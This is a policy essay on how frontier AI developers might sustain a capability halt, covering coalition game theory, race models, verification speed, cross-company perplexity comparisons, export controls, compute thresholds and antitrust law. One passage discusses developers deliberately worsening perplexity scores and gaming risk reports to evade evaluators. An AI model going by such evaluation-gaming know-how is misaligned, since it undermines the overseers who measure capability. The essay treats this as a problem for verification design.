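Pollution cuts add up, so one departure among many does limited damage, but a halt fails as soon as one capable developer breaks it. The departure of a necessary member therefore harms the others far more than in Barrett's model, and they have much less reason to maintain the halt without it.

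### Five developers, one of which leaves

In the invented industry of five developers, a one-year halt needs Ash, Birch, and Cedar to join. Ash is already at the ceiling, Birch is two months away from it, and Cedar is six months away. Elm and Fir are more than a year away, so the halt does not need them.

Suppose every developer gains 3 for each month the frontier stays at the ceiling, because the world is safer. A member loses 2 for each month the agreement keeps it at the ceiling. The first developer to pass the ceiling gains 9 from new customers. If the halt lasts the full year, the three members start again from the same level and none of them gets the 9.

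| Developer | If all three stay | If it leaves and the others keep waiting | Better off leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 36 − 24 = 12 | 0 + 9 = 9 | No |
| Birch | 36 − 20 = 16 | 6 + 9 = 15 | No |
| Cedar | 36 − 12 = 24 | 18 + 9 = 27 | Yes |

The coalition is large enough to hold the ceiling for a year, but Cedar gains by leaving. Without Cedar, the halt would last six months. Birch would then get 10 by staying and 15 by leaving, so it would leave too. That would leave Ash with 2 if it waited alone and 9 if it moved on. If the halt lasts, Elm and Fir each get 36 without joining, which is more than any member gets.

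If Cedar foresaw this chain of departures, it would stay, because it gets nothing without a halt. But it might leave, gambling that the others would keep waiting. The two stability conditions consider only one departure at a time.

### A clause that makes the promise conditional

A minimum participation clause says that a commitment takes effect only once named parties, or a set number of them, have accepted it. Suppose the agreement starts only when Ash, Birch and Cedar have all signed, and lapses if any of them withdraws. Cedar can no longer leave and have the others wait for it. It must choose between 24 with the agreement and 0 without it. Birch must choose between 16 and 0, and Ash between 12 and 9, so all three sign.

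The rule for when the agreement lapses matters as much as the rule for when it starts, and the other members must be willing to use it. They are willing in this case, because if Cedar left, Ash would get 6 by waiting with Birch and 9 by resuming work. If Ash preferred to keep waiting, Cedar could leave without expecting Ash to resume.

Cedar could also sign, spend six months catching up, and then break out. If it must announce its withdrawal, Ash and Birch resume at the same moment, nobody gets the 9, and Cedar ends up with 18 instead of 24. If it breaks out secretly, it gets 27, so the clause keeps Cedar in only if the others can see what it is doing.

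### Every necessary member gets a veto

The restraint can't start until every named developer signs, so any of them can block it or demand something in return for signing, such as money, computing power, a higher ceiling or an exemption for its favourite line of research. Together, Ash, Birch and Cedar get 52 with the agreement and 9 without it, a gain of 43. If each insisted on gaining 15, their demands would add up to 45 and the deal would fail, although all three would have gained from it.

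The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which accounted for about 36% of those emissions, withdrew its support in 2001. Without the United States, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia, which accounted for about 17%, ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, months after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

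A clause for AI should name particular developers, because a rule requiring any three to sign would let Ash, Elm and Fir start a halt that Birch could end in two months. It also shouldn't name developers the halt doesn't depend on. If it listed all five, Elm and Fir could hold up the halt.

A one-year halt from August 2026 would have given each of ten developers a veto. Four of them are Chinese, so Beijing would probably have had one too. If each developer had a 90% chance of accepting, independently of the others, all ten would accept about 35% of the time. A 90-day halt would have needed only Anthropic and OpenAI, so the chance would be 81% on the same assumption. An agreement could weaken the vetoes by setting a longer halt for each larger group that signs. A holdout could then shorten the halt but not prevent it.

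### Racing without an agreement

If the negotiations fail, the developers go back to racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

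A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ = 2 and e = 1, they give these risks.

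| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more information both make the race more dangerous. If every team can see the ranking, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut precautions to stay in front, while one far ahead can be careful and still win. Halving the enmity between teams (e) reduces the five-team risk from 60% to 20% when teams have no information, and from 67% to 45% when they have full information.

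There are exceptions. If capability matters much more than haste and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. When enmity is low and haste matters a lot, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, teams choose once and compete for a single prize, and every precaution slows them down. Real developers can change course when a rival does, and some customers pay for reliability.

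The result about information matters less for a coalition, though it seems to count against publishing perplexity scores. The teams in the model have no agreement, so they can't use information to check whether anyone is keeping to one. Developers can also already test each other's public models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* concedes that publishing the company's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but treats the urgency of shared safety measures as more important.

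### What developers say they will do if others don't

Some developers have written down how their restraint depends on their competitors. OpenAI's Charter, which Felstead quotes, contains the oldest such promise: if a safety-conscious project whose values OpenAI shares comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the race model, this would reduce the number of teams by one. But the promise applies only when OpenAI is behind, and OpenAI decides whether the other project qualifies.

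Two more recent policies let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mengesha described it, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer has passed a capability threshold without them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards after confirming that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that rival.

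The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made a broader reservation. It said the company's decision to adopt the framework's protocols at all could depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

A single developer above the danger threshold without protections can trigger the Anthropic and OpenAI clauses, which implies that every developer above the threshold has to join. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 arguably met that condition for hacking in August. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted users in November, so a company may keep its safeguards even when its policy lets it drop them. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival that triggered its clause, but this requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

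If every developer made Google DeepMind's reservation about joining, each could wait indefinitely for the others. A minimum participation clause would solve that problem because all the promises would take effect at once. The clause would also have to specify which developers "the field" includes, and none of these policies does that.

### How quickly members must catch a cheat

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to keep members honest, but it has to be fast. Suppose the agreement is worth v a month to a member and has T months left. The member can gain an extra x a month by secretly breaking it, until the others find out after d months and the agreement ends. Cheating then brings in x × d and costs v × (T − d), so the member does better by staying honest if

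d ≤ v × T / (v + x)

With v = 1, x = 3 and a year left, the other members have to discover a breach within three months. With four months left, they have only one month. Inspections therefore need to become faster as an agreement nears its end, unless the members expect to renew it.

Embedded evaluators could meet that deadline if they can see training runs as they happen. Waiting for the finished model would often take too long, and a developer that used the model only internally might never be caught. Written reports are easier to manipulate. thezvi doesn't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's AI law, SB 53, alongside its own policy.

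Evaluators could also tell the other members only whether a company had complied, not its methods or scores. This would limit the harm that information does in the race model. It might also ease the antitrust problem, since Felstead lists sharing competitively sensitive information among the legal risks.

### Comparing perplexity between companies

Even honest evaluators need a measure that is comparable across companies. Perplexity per token isn't, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This makes each token easier to predict, so comparing perplexity per token directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a fixed limit than they are.

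Two companies could have equally good models that give a 1,000-byte passage (about 1,000 characters of ordinary English or code) the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 190. One company might split the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320.

First company: 190 / 250 = 0.76

Second company: 190 / 320 = 0.59

The second model seems to have passed the 0.68 to 0.70 window that worries Pachocki, although it predicts the text no better than the first. A company could also exploit the difference by splitting the passage into 200 longer tokens. Its model would then score 0.95, which looks worse than GPT-4's 0.91.

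OpenAI employees replied to this objection that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. It is, for this particular problem. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whom thezvi quotes, suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = 190 / (ln 2 × 1,000) = 0.27

Both models now get the same score. Microsoft's figure of 0.819 is close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. It is already comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokens and had permission to use the same test text. OpenAI's scores over time may not be fully comparable with each other, since thezvi mentions a concern that they don't correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

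The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which may resemble their training data. It warns that GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores on code are a poor guide to their general ability because of what they were trained on. Evaluators could use several kinds of text written after the models finished training, and keep the text secret from the developers.

That would also make deliberate cheating harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is easy on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

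Precision matters more as models improve. OpenAI expects that as perplexity approaches its unknown minimum, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence. The window Pachocki worries about is 0.02 wide, so an error of 0.01 in either direction could change whether a developer appears to have entered it.

Some companies may have legal reasons not to publish. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and is in a quiet period until 14 December. thezvi thinks that releasing a perplexity chart now could expose the company to claims that the figures belonged in its prospectus. Disclosing the figures confidentially to an evaluator might reduce that risk.

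### Reasons to stay that the models leave out

A developer that breaks the ceiling might cause an accident that hurts the developer itself. In the five-developer example, suppose breaking the ceiling gives Cedar a 10% chance of an accident that would reduce its payoff by 40. Its expected payoff from leaving falls from 27 to 23, less than the 24 it gets by staying, so the coalition is stable without any clause. The risk deters Cedar only if Cedar believes in it. Sam Altman seems to believe in the risk more since July. He called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

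Liability raises the expected cost of an accident. Amodei wants AI companies to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If most developers had accepted a standard, a court might treat it as evidence of what reasonable care means, and a company that had just abandoned it would have a weak defense. But thezvi thinks liability alone wouldn't give companies the right incentives. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

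Staff can also discourage a developer from leaving. A developer that broke an agreement its own researchers had asked for might lose some of them to a rival that kept its word. But most employees at the leading companies did not sign the July letter, and some would be glad to resume work. Recruits' stated motives are not entirely reliable either. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want a job there.

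Investors mostly push against restraint. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI narrative, so a long halt would upset many people besides the developers' shareholders.

The best reason to stay may be that developers deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that cheats this year will find it harder to get an agreement next year, and the others can punish it by resuming the race. FAO describes a repeated version of the treaty model. With one set of numbers, up to 67 countries, far more than ten developers, can sustain full cooperation in that model if they care almost as much about the future as about the present.

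But this reasoning holds only if a developer that cheats still needs its rivals' cooperation afterwards. A developer that believes its next model could automate AI research, and put the developer permanently ahead, has much less to fear from their retaliation. Developers are most likely to believe this near the capability levels at which Amodei and Pachocki most want them to slow down.

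## Binding developers that do not join

A one-year halt from August 2026 would have needed to cover ten developers, six American and four Chinese. A federal law could have bound the six American developers without their consent. No US law could order the four Chinese developers to stop, but American suppliers could slow them down. Slowing the nearest developer outside the halt would make the halt last longer without requiring any developer's agreement.

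### Who controls the hardware

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. Google, AMD and Amazon are the main American alternatives, and Huawei is the main Chinese one. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced American designs. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. Many developers rent the chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

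Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve a developer that breaks a limit. A cloud company can also see how many chips a customer runs together and for how long, which is a good clue to whether the customer is training a large model. It can't easily tell what the model will be able to do.

Suppliers' refusal to serve developers that do not join has the same weakness as restraint, because a developer that needs chips needs only one willing supplier. A refusal by nine cloud companies achieves little if a tenth has enough capacity and is willing to sell it. Refusal works better further up the supply chain, where there are fewer companies to persuade, and would be most effective at TSMC or ASML.

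Export controls already use this method against China, but they don't apply when one American company sells to another. To stop Safe Superintelligence or Reflection, suppliers would have to voluntarily stop supplying them, or Congress would have to pass a law. Voluntary action seems unlikely because Nvidia has invested in both companies and SpaceX earns $150 million a month from Reflection.

### What Nvidia's signature covers

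Nvidia, the main chip supplier, signed the White House Accord, but the Accord's duties, as Hindustan Times summarises them, fall on companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Nvidia also builds models and, according to Tom's Hardware, released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, with 550 billion parameters and a score somewhat below that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. By signing, Nvidia therefore committed to internal controls, audits and a board committee for models like Nemotron, but not to refuse chips to anyone or to ask customers what they are training.

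The chief executives of AMD and Microsoft attended the ceremony but did not sign. Even if the Accord did cover chip sales, a developer that Nvidia turned away could have tried AMD's chips or Microsoft's cloud.

Nvidia has started to monitor some customers, mostly under pressure. On 30 November it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, recalls that an industry group including Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Tracking would reveal that a chip had been moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but a developer in Shenzhen could still rent a chip in Singapore without the tracking revealing it.

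On 1 December, Jensen Huang conceded under oath that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

### Rented chips

Until 19 November, a Chinese developer could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. A Commerce Department rule now restricts this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that anyone exporting advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

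That unit is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so

989 × 16 = 15,824 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,824 = about 760 chips

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H200s would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The largest training runs now probably exceed 10²⁶, so the limit rules out frontier training at any one site. Linked sites count as one. The rule also covers a customer from a third country that trains a model for a Chinese company. If a foreign customer won't say who uses its data centre, the exporter must assume that the rule applies.

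The rule's main weakness is that it governs shipments, so a data centre that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose by renting them to Moonshot. The rule also exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, and someone will have to police that exemption. It removed an earlier control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, although ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* indicates that the administration was not enforcing that control.

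### The bills in the defence package

Amodei argues in his November essay that the United States should seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Congress is close to tightening those controls. As of 4 December, three export bills were not yet law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

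The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated draft that makes it permanent. The Act would also restrict Chinese access to such chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to be trackable.

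The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. As introduced in April, it gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The latest version still begins with negotiation. It lets companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with US permission, while an earlier draft would have banned such work.

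Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January to advance a bill that would let Congress block export licences, over the objections of David Sacks. He endorsed a post arguing that the bill would limit the President's options in dealing with China.

These bills would mainly change how easily a president can reverse course. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments. If Alibaba's chips were all H200s and ran at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. According to Lawfare, Chinese buyers could redirect chips once they were inside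 the country, and the sales cap would have let in about twice as many H200-equivalents as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

### How much slower Moonshot would get

Suppose that a developer's capability rises in step with the logarithm of its effective computing power, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose also that methods improve 2.8-fold a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and that Moonshot would otherwise double its chips every year. If controls froze its chip supply on the first day of a halt, it would keep

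ln 2.8 / (ln 2.8 + ln 2) = 1.03 / 1.72 = 60% of its speed

At the common pace of 14 points a year, that leaves 8.4. In August Moonshot was 5.15 points behind Claude Fable 5, so an all-American halt would have lasted

5.15 / 8.4 = 0.61 years, or 7.4 months

instead of 4.4. That is a useful gain, but a one-year halt would still have needed Moonshot's consent. If the loss of Claude's outputs then halved its remaining speed to 4.2 points a year, it would have taken 14.7 months, and the other three Chinese developers would have taken longer. In that case a US law and two kinds of denial could have replaced all ten signatures.

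This is close to the best case. Neither denial would work from the first day, because Moonshot would keep its existing chips and its access to models already on sale. It could also rent chips, smuggle them or buy them from Huawei. However, the calculation assumes that having fewer chips would not slow Moonshot's search for better methods. It probably would, since researchers need chips for experiments.

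According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Match Act, Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips this year, less than 1% of US-designed production after adjusting for quality. But Lawfare's comparison implies that Chinese factories would make roughly 450,000 H200-equivalents in 2026. Running together at 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a week. China could therefore still train one very large model if the government or a few companies pooled their chips, but the shortage would make it hard for several developers to run experiments, train large models and serve customers at the same time.

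### Whom the AI laws catch

A legislature can bind developers in the United States that do not join, which suppliers won't do. Existing laws cover developers based on computing power and sometimes revenue.

California's SB 53 puts its full duties on a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Developers that meet only the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after late amendments, closely follows California's thresholds. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and its duties apply to foreign companies that put such a model on the European market.

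In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes a federal rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

| Rule | OpenAI | Reflection AI | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, full duties | Yes | No, because of its revenue | Only if it passes both tests |
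| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Yes, if Beam is on offer in Europe | Yes, if Kimi K3 took over 10²⁵ operations |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes, because of its spending | On paper, if it passes the tests |

Reflection's lease from SpaceX alone costs $1.8 billion a year. Assuming that most of the lease is for research, the company would count as large under Anthropic's spending test. It counts as small under California's revenue test. The reinforcement learning run for Beam used about 7 million hours on Nvidia's GB300 chips. If the chips ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak speed, the run took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the European threshold even without counting pretraining.

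Safe Superintelligence falls outside the European rule for a different reason, which is that it has put nothing on the market. To cover the company, a law would have to apply during training and regardless of revenue. Only part of California's law meets both conditions.

Fixed computing thresholds also become less effective over time. At Ho and colleagues' rate, after 27 months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶. A threshold that catches every dangerous model today would by then miss some that are just as dangerous. This is a bigger problem for safeguards than for a ceiling, because the first developer to reach a new ceiling will usually have spent a lot.

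These laws also fall well short of binding developers to a limit. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose their risks and safety practices. The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and its regulators can order them to withdraw a model, though not weights that people have already downloaded.

### What Congress might pass

The federal government has shown that it can bind a single developer quickly. Claude Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday in June. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce Department sent a private letter that Friday restricting access by foreigners, including those inside the United States, and Anthropic took the model offline the same day. The letter was based on export control, so it governed who could use a finished model and could not have stopped Anthropic from training the next one.

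A capability limit for every US developer would need a new law. The most relevant bill seems to be the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting, perhaps without her Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that her new version would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build their successors. Those disclosures and audits would give regulators some of the information they'd need for Amodei's speed limit, but the bill would not impose one.

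Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes the Senate usually requires. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Amodei has few open allies so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Unless Trump changes his mind, a binding limit before 2029 looks unlikely.

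### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Without a law, the developers would have to agree among themselves, and the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them or their effects. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms.

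Holland & Knight thinks a pacing agreement could count as a restriction of output, and that a safety motive would probably not save the agreement if a court classed it as a bare restriction. In two of the cases the firm cites, the Supreme Court ruled against groups that claimed to serve the public. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to take new cases defending the poor until the city of Washington raised their fees.

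On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs count the public replies to Amodei's essay as most of the alleged agreement, and trace the coordination back to the employees' letter of July.

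The case looks weak on that evidence. In his reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier but promised only to admit independent evaluators. Agreeing with a competitor's essay does not amount to agreeing to delay a model. A signed ceiling with inspectors would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

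The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone, and that all of them may ask the government for rules or exemptions. That leaves the developers two lawful options, and slowing down alone fails within weeks if a rival is close.

### Waivers and other remedies

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if the government takes no part in them. Altman has been more willing to start without a waiver, treating talks about perplexity as part of the Accord's work. The Accord does not change the Sherman Act, but competitors can generally compare safety tests or fund joint research, which supports Altman's position on talks. Holland & Knight thinks courts would treat joint safety research much more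 favorably than a joint decision to slow down, provided each company sets its own timetable.

A waiver from the executive branch would help only partly. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them over a plan, but subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue. A law on cooperative research limits damages for joint ventures that notify the government, but Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them an antitrust defence. Governments have used it to get more of things such as medical supplies in the pandemic, so it would be an awkward basis for an agreement to produce less.

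The secure remedy is an act of Congress that either exempts specified safety agreements or imposes a direct limit. A direct limit would also bind developers that do not join, so if developers can get Congress to act at all, they have good reason to ask for a direct limit.

### More members, more exposure

In August, Anthropic could lawfully have stopped alone, which would have gained about 20 days. To gain 4.4 months, it would have needed an agreement with OpenAI. Adding Google, Meta and xAI to that agreement would have put three more companies at risk of legal action without gaining any more time.

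If no outsider can undo a restraint, the members' customers cannot get a better model elsewhere. Under the rule of reason, a pact does little damage to competition if outsiders can undo it in a month, but a great deal if it holds for a year. In an antitrust suit, the plaintiffs' best evidence of harm would therefore be the same evidence the developers would use to show that their safety agreement works.

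Damages grow with membership too. Defendants who lose such a case owe three times the loss, and a court can make any one member pay the full amount. If a year's halt cost each of 50 million subscribers $2 a month, they would lose $1.2 billion in total and the defendants would owe $3.6 billion.

Using suppliers to enforce the agreement would add another risk. If several developers persuaded Nvidia and the cloud companies not to serve a start-up that refused to join, the start-up could call it a group boycott, a long-established antitrust offence. Google and SpaceX would be especially exposed to this claim because they rent computing power to competitors.

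### Do such rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks complains that audits burden start-ups more than big companies, and the arithmetic supports him. A $20 million annual compliance programme would cost 4% of revenue at a company that earned $500 million a year and 0.1% at one that earned $20 billion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, and that critics fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation.

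Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion, but he wants the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the rules aggressively, whereas Sacks wants fewer rules. He believes Amodei is sincere but finds that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making competitors adopt tests it already runs. He expects embedded evaluators either to depend on the company's money or to earn so much less than its staff that they end up applying for jobs there. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

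The usual reply to Sacks is that thresholds exempt small companies. That is true of a ten-person start-up, but a revenue threshold also exempts Reflection. Anthropic's spending test seems better because it covers Reflection without affecting firms that are actually small.

Unlike an audit, a ceiling on capability binds the leader first, and everyone below may keep improving until they draw level. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would likewise hold back Anthropic more than Mistral. Limits on capability therefore favor incumbents less than audits do. The one large exception is that nobody can overtake the leader while the ceiling lasts. Anthropic was fifth on Epoch's index in August 2025 and first a year later. A ceiling in 2025 would have let it catch OpenAI but not pass it. If a company proposes a ceiling while it is ahead, people will probably notice that it benefits.

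Karpf's objection seems to me the harder one to answer, and the best response is to accept most of it. If public officials set the limit and choose and pay the evaluators, the developers who asked for the rule have less control over how it works. Anthropic's own framework does this in part, by giving government the power to block a deployment and by including fines that rise with global revenue.

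### China without an agreement

The US government can deny Chinese developers chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing power and access to American models, and it can punish companies that help them. But it can't order Moonshot to stop training, inspect Zhipu's work or make either company protect a model before publishing the weights. Denying these resources adds months before Chinese developers exceed a ceiling, but it does very little to enforce safeguards, because Zhipu has already trained models dangerous enough to need them.

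Huang argues that tighter controls give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. The Business Times considers this the strongest remaining objection. Its weight depends on how long the restraint lasts. Huawei is unlikely to close so large a gap during a 90-day halt. Even over two years it would need better chipmaking machines, which the Match Act aims to deny it, but over a decade Huang may well be right.

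Altman has suggested using access to frontier models and markets as leverage, according to Axios. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good precedent. It restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined. Chinese AI developers would be harder to tempt because they have a large market at home and have been accessing American models without permission.

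Chips are what Chinese developers want most, so relief from export controls is the obvious offer to make for Beijing's signature. This would be risky because the chips, once delivered, would keep speeding up Chinese developers even if Beijing broke its word. If Beijing withdrew after a year, they would close the remaining gap with American developers sooner than if there had been no deal. Washington would do better to release chips in small batches, each after an inspection.
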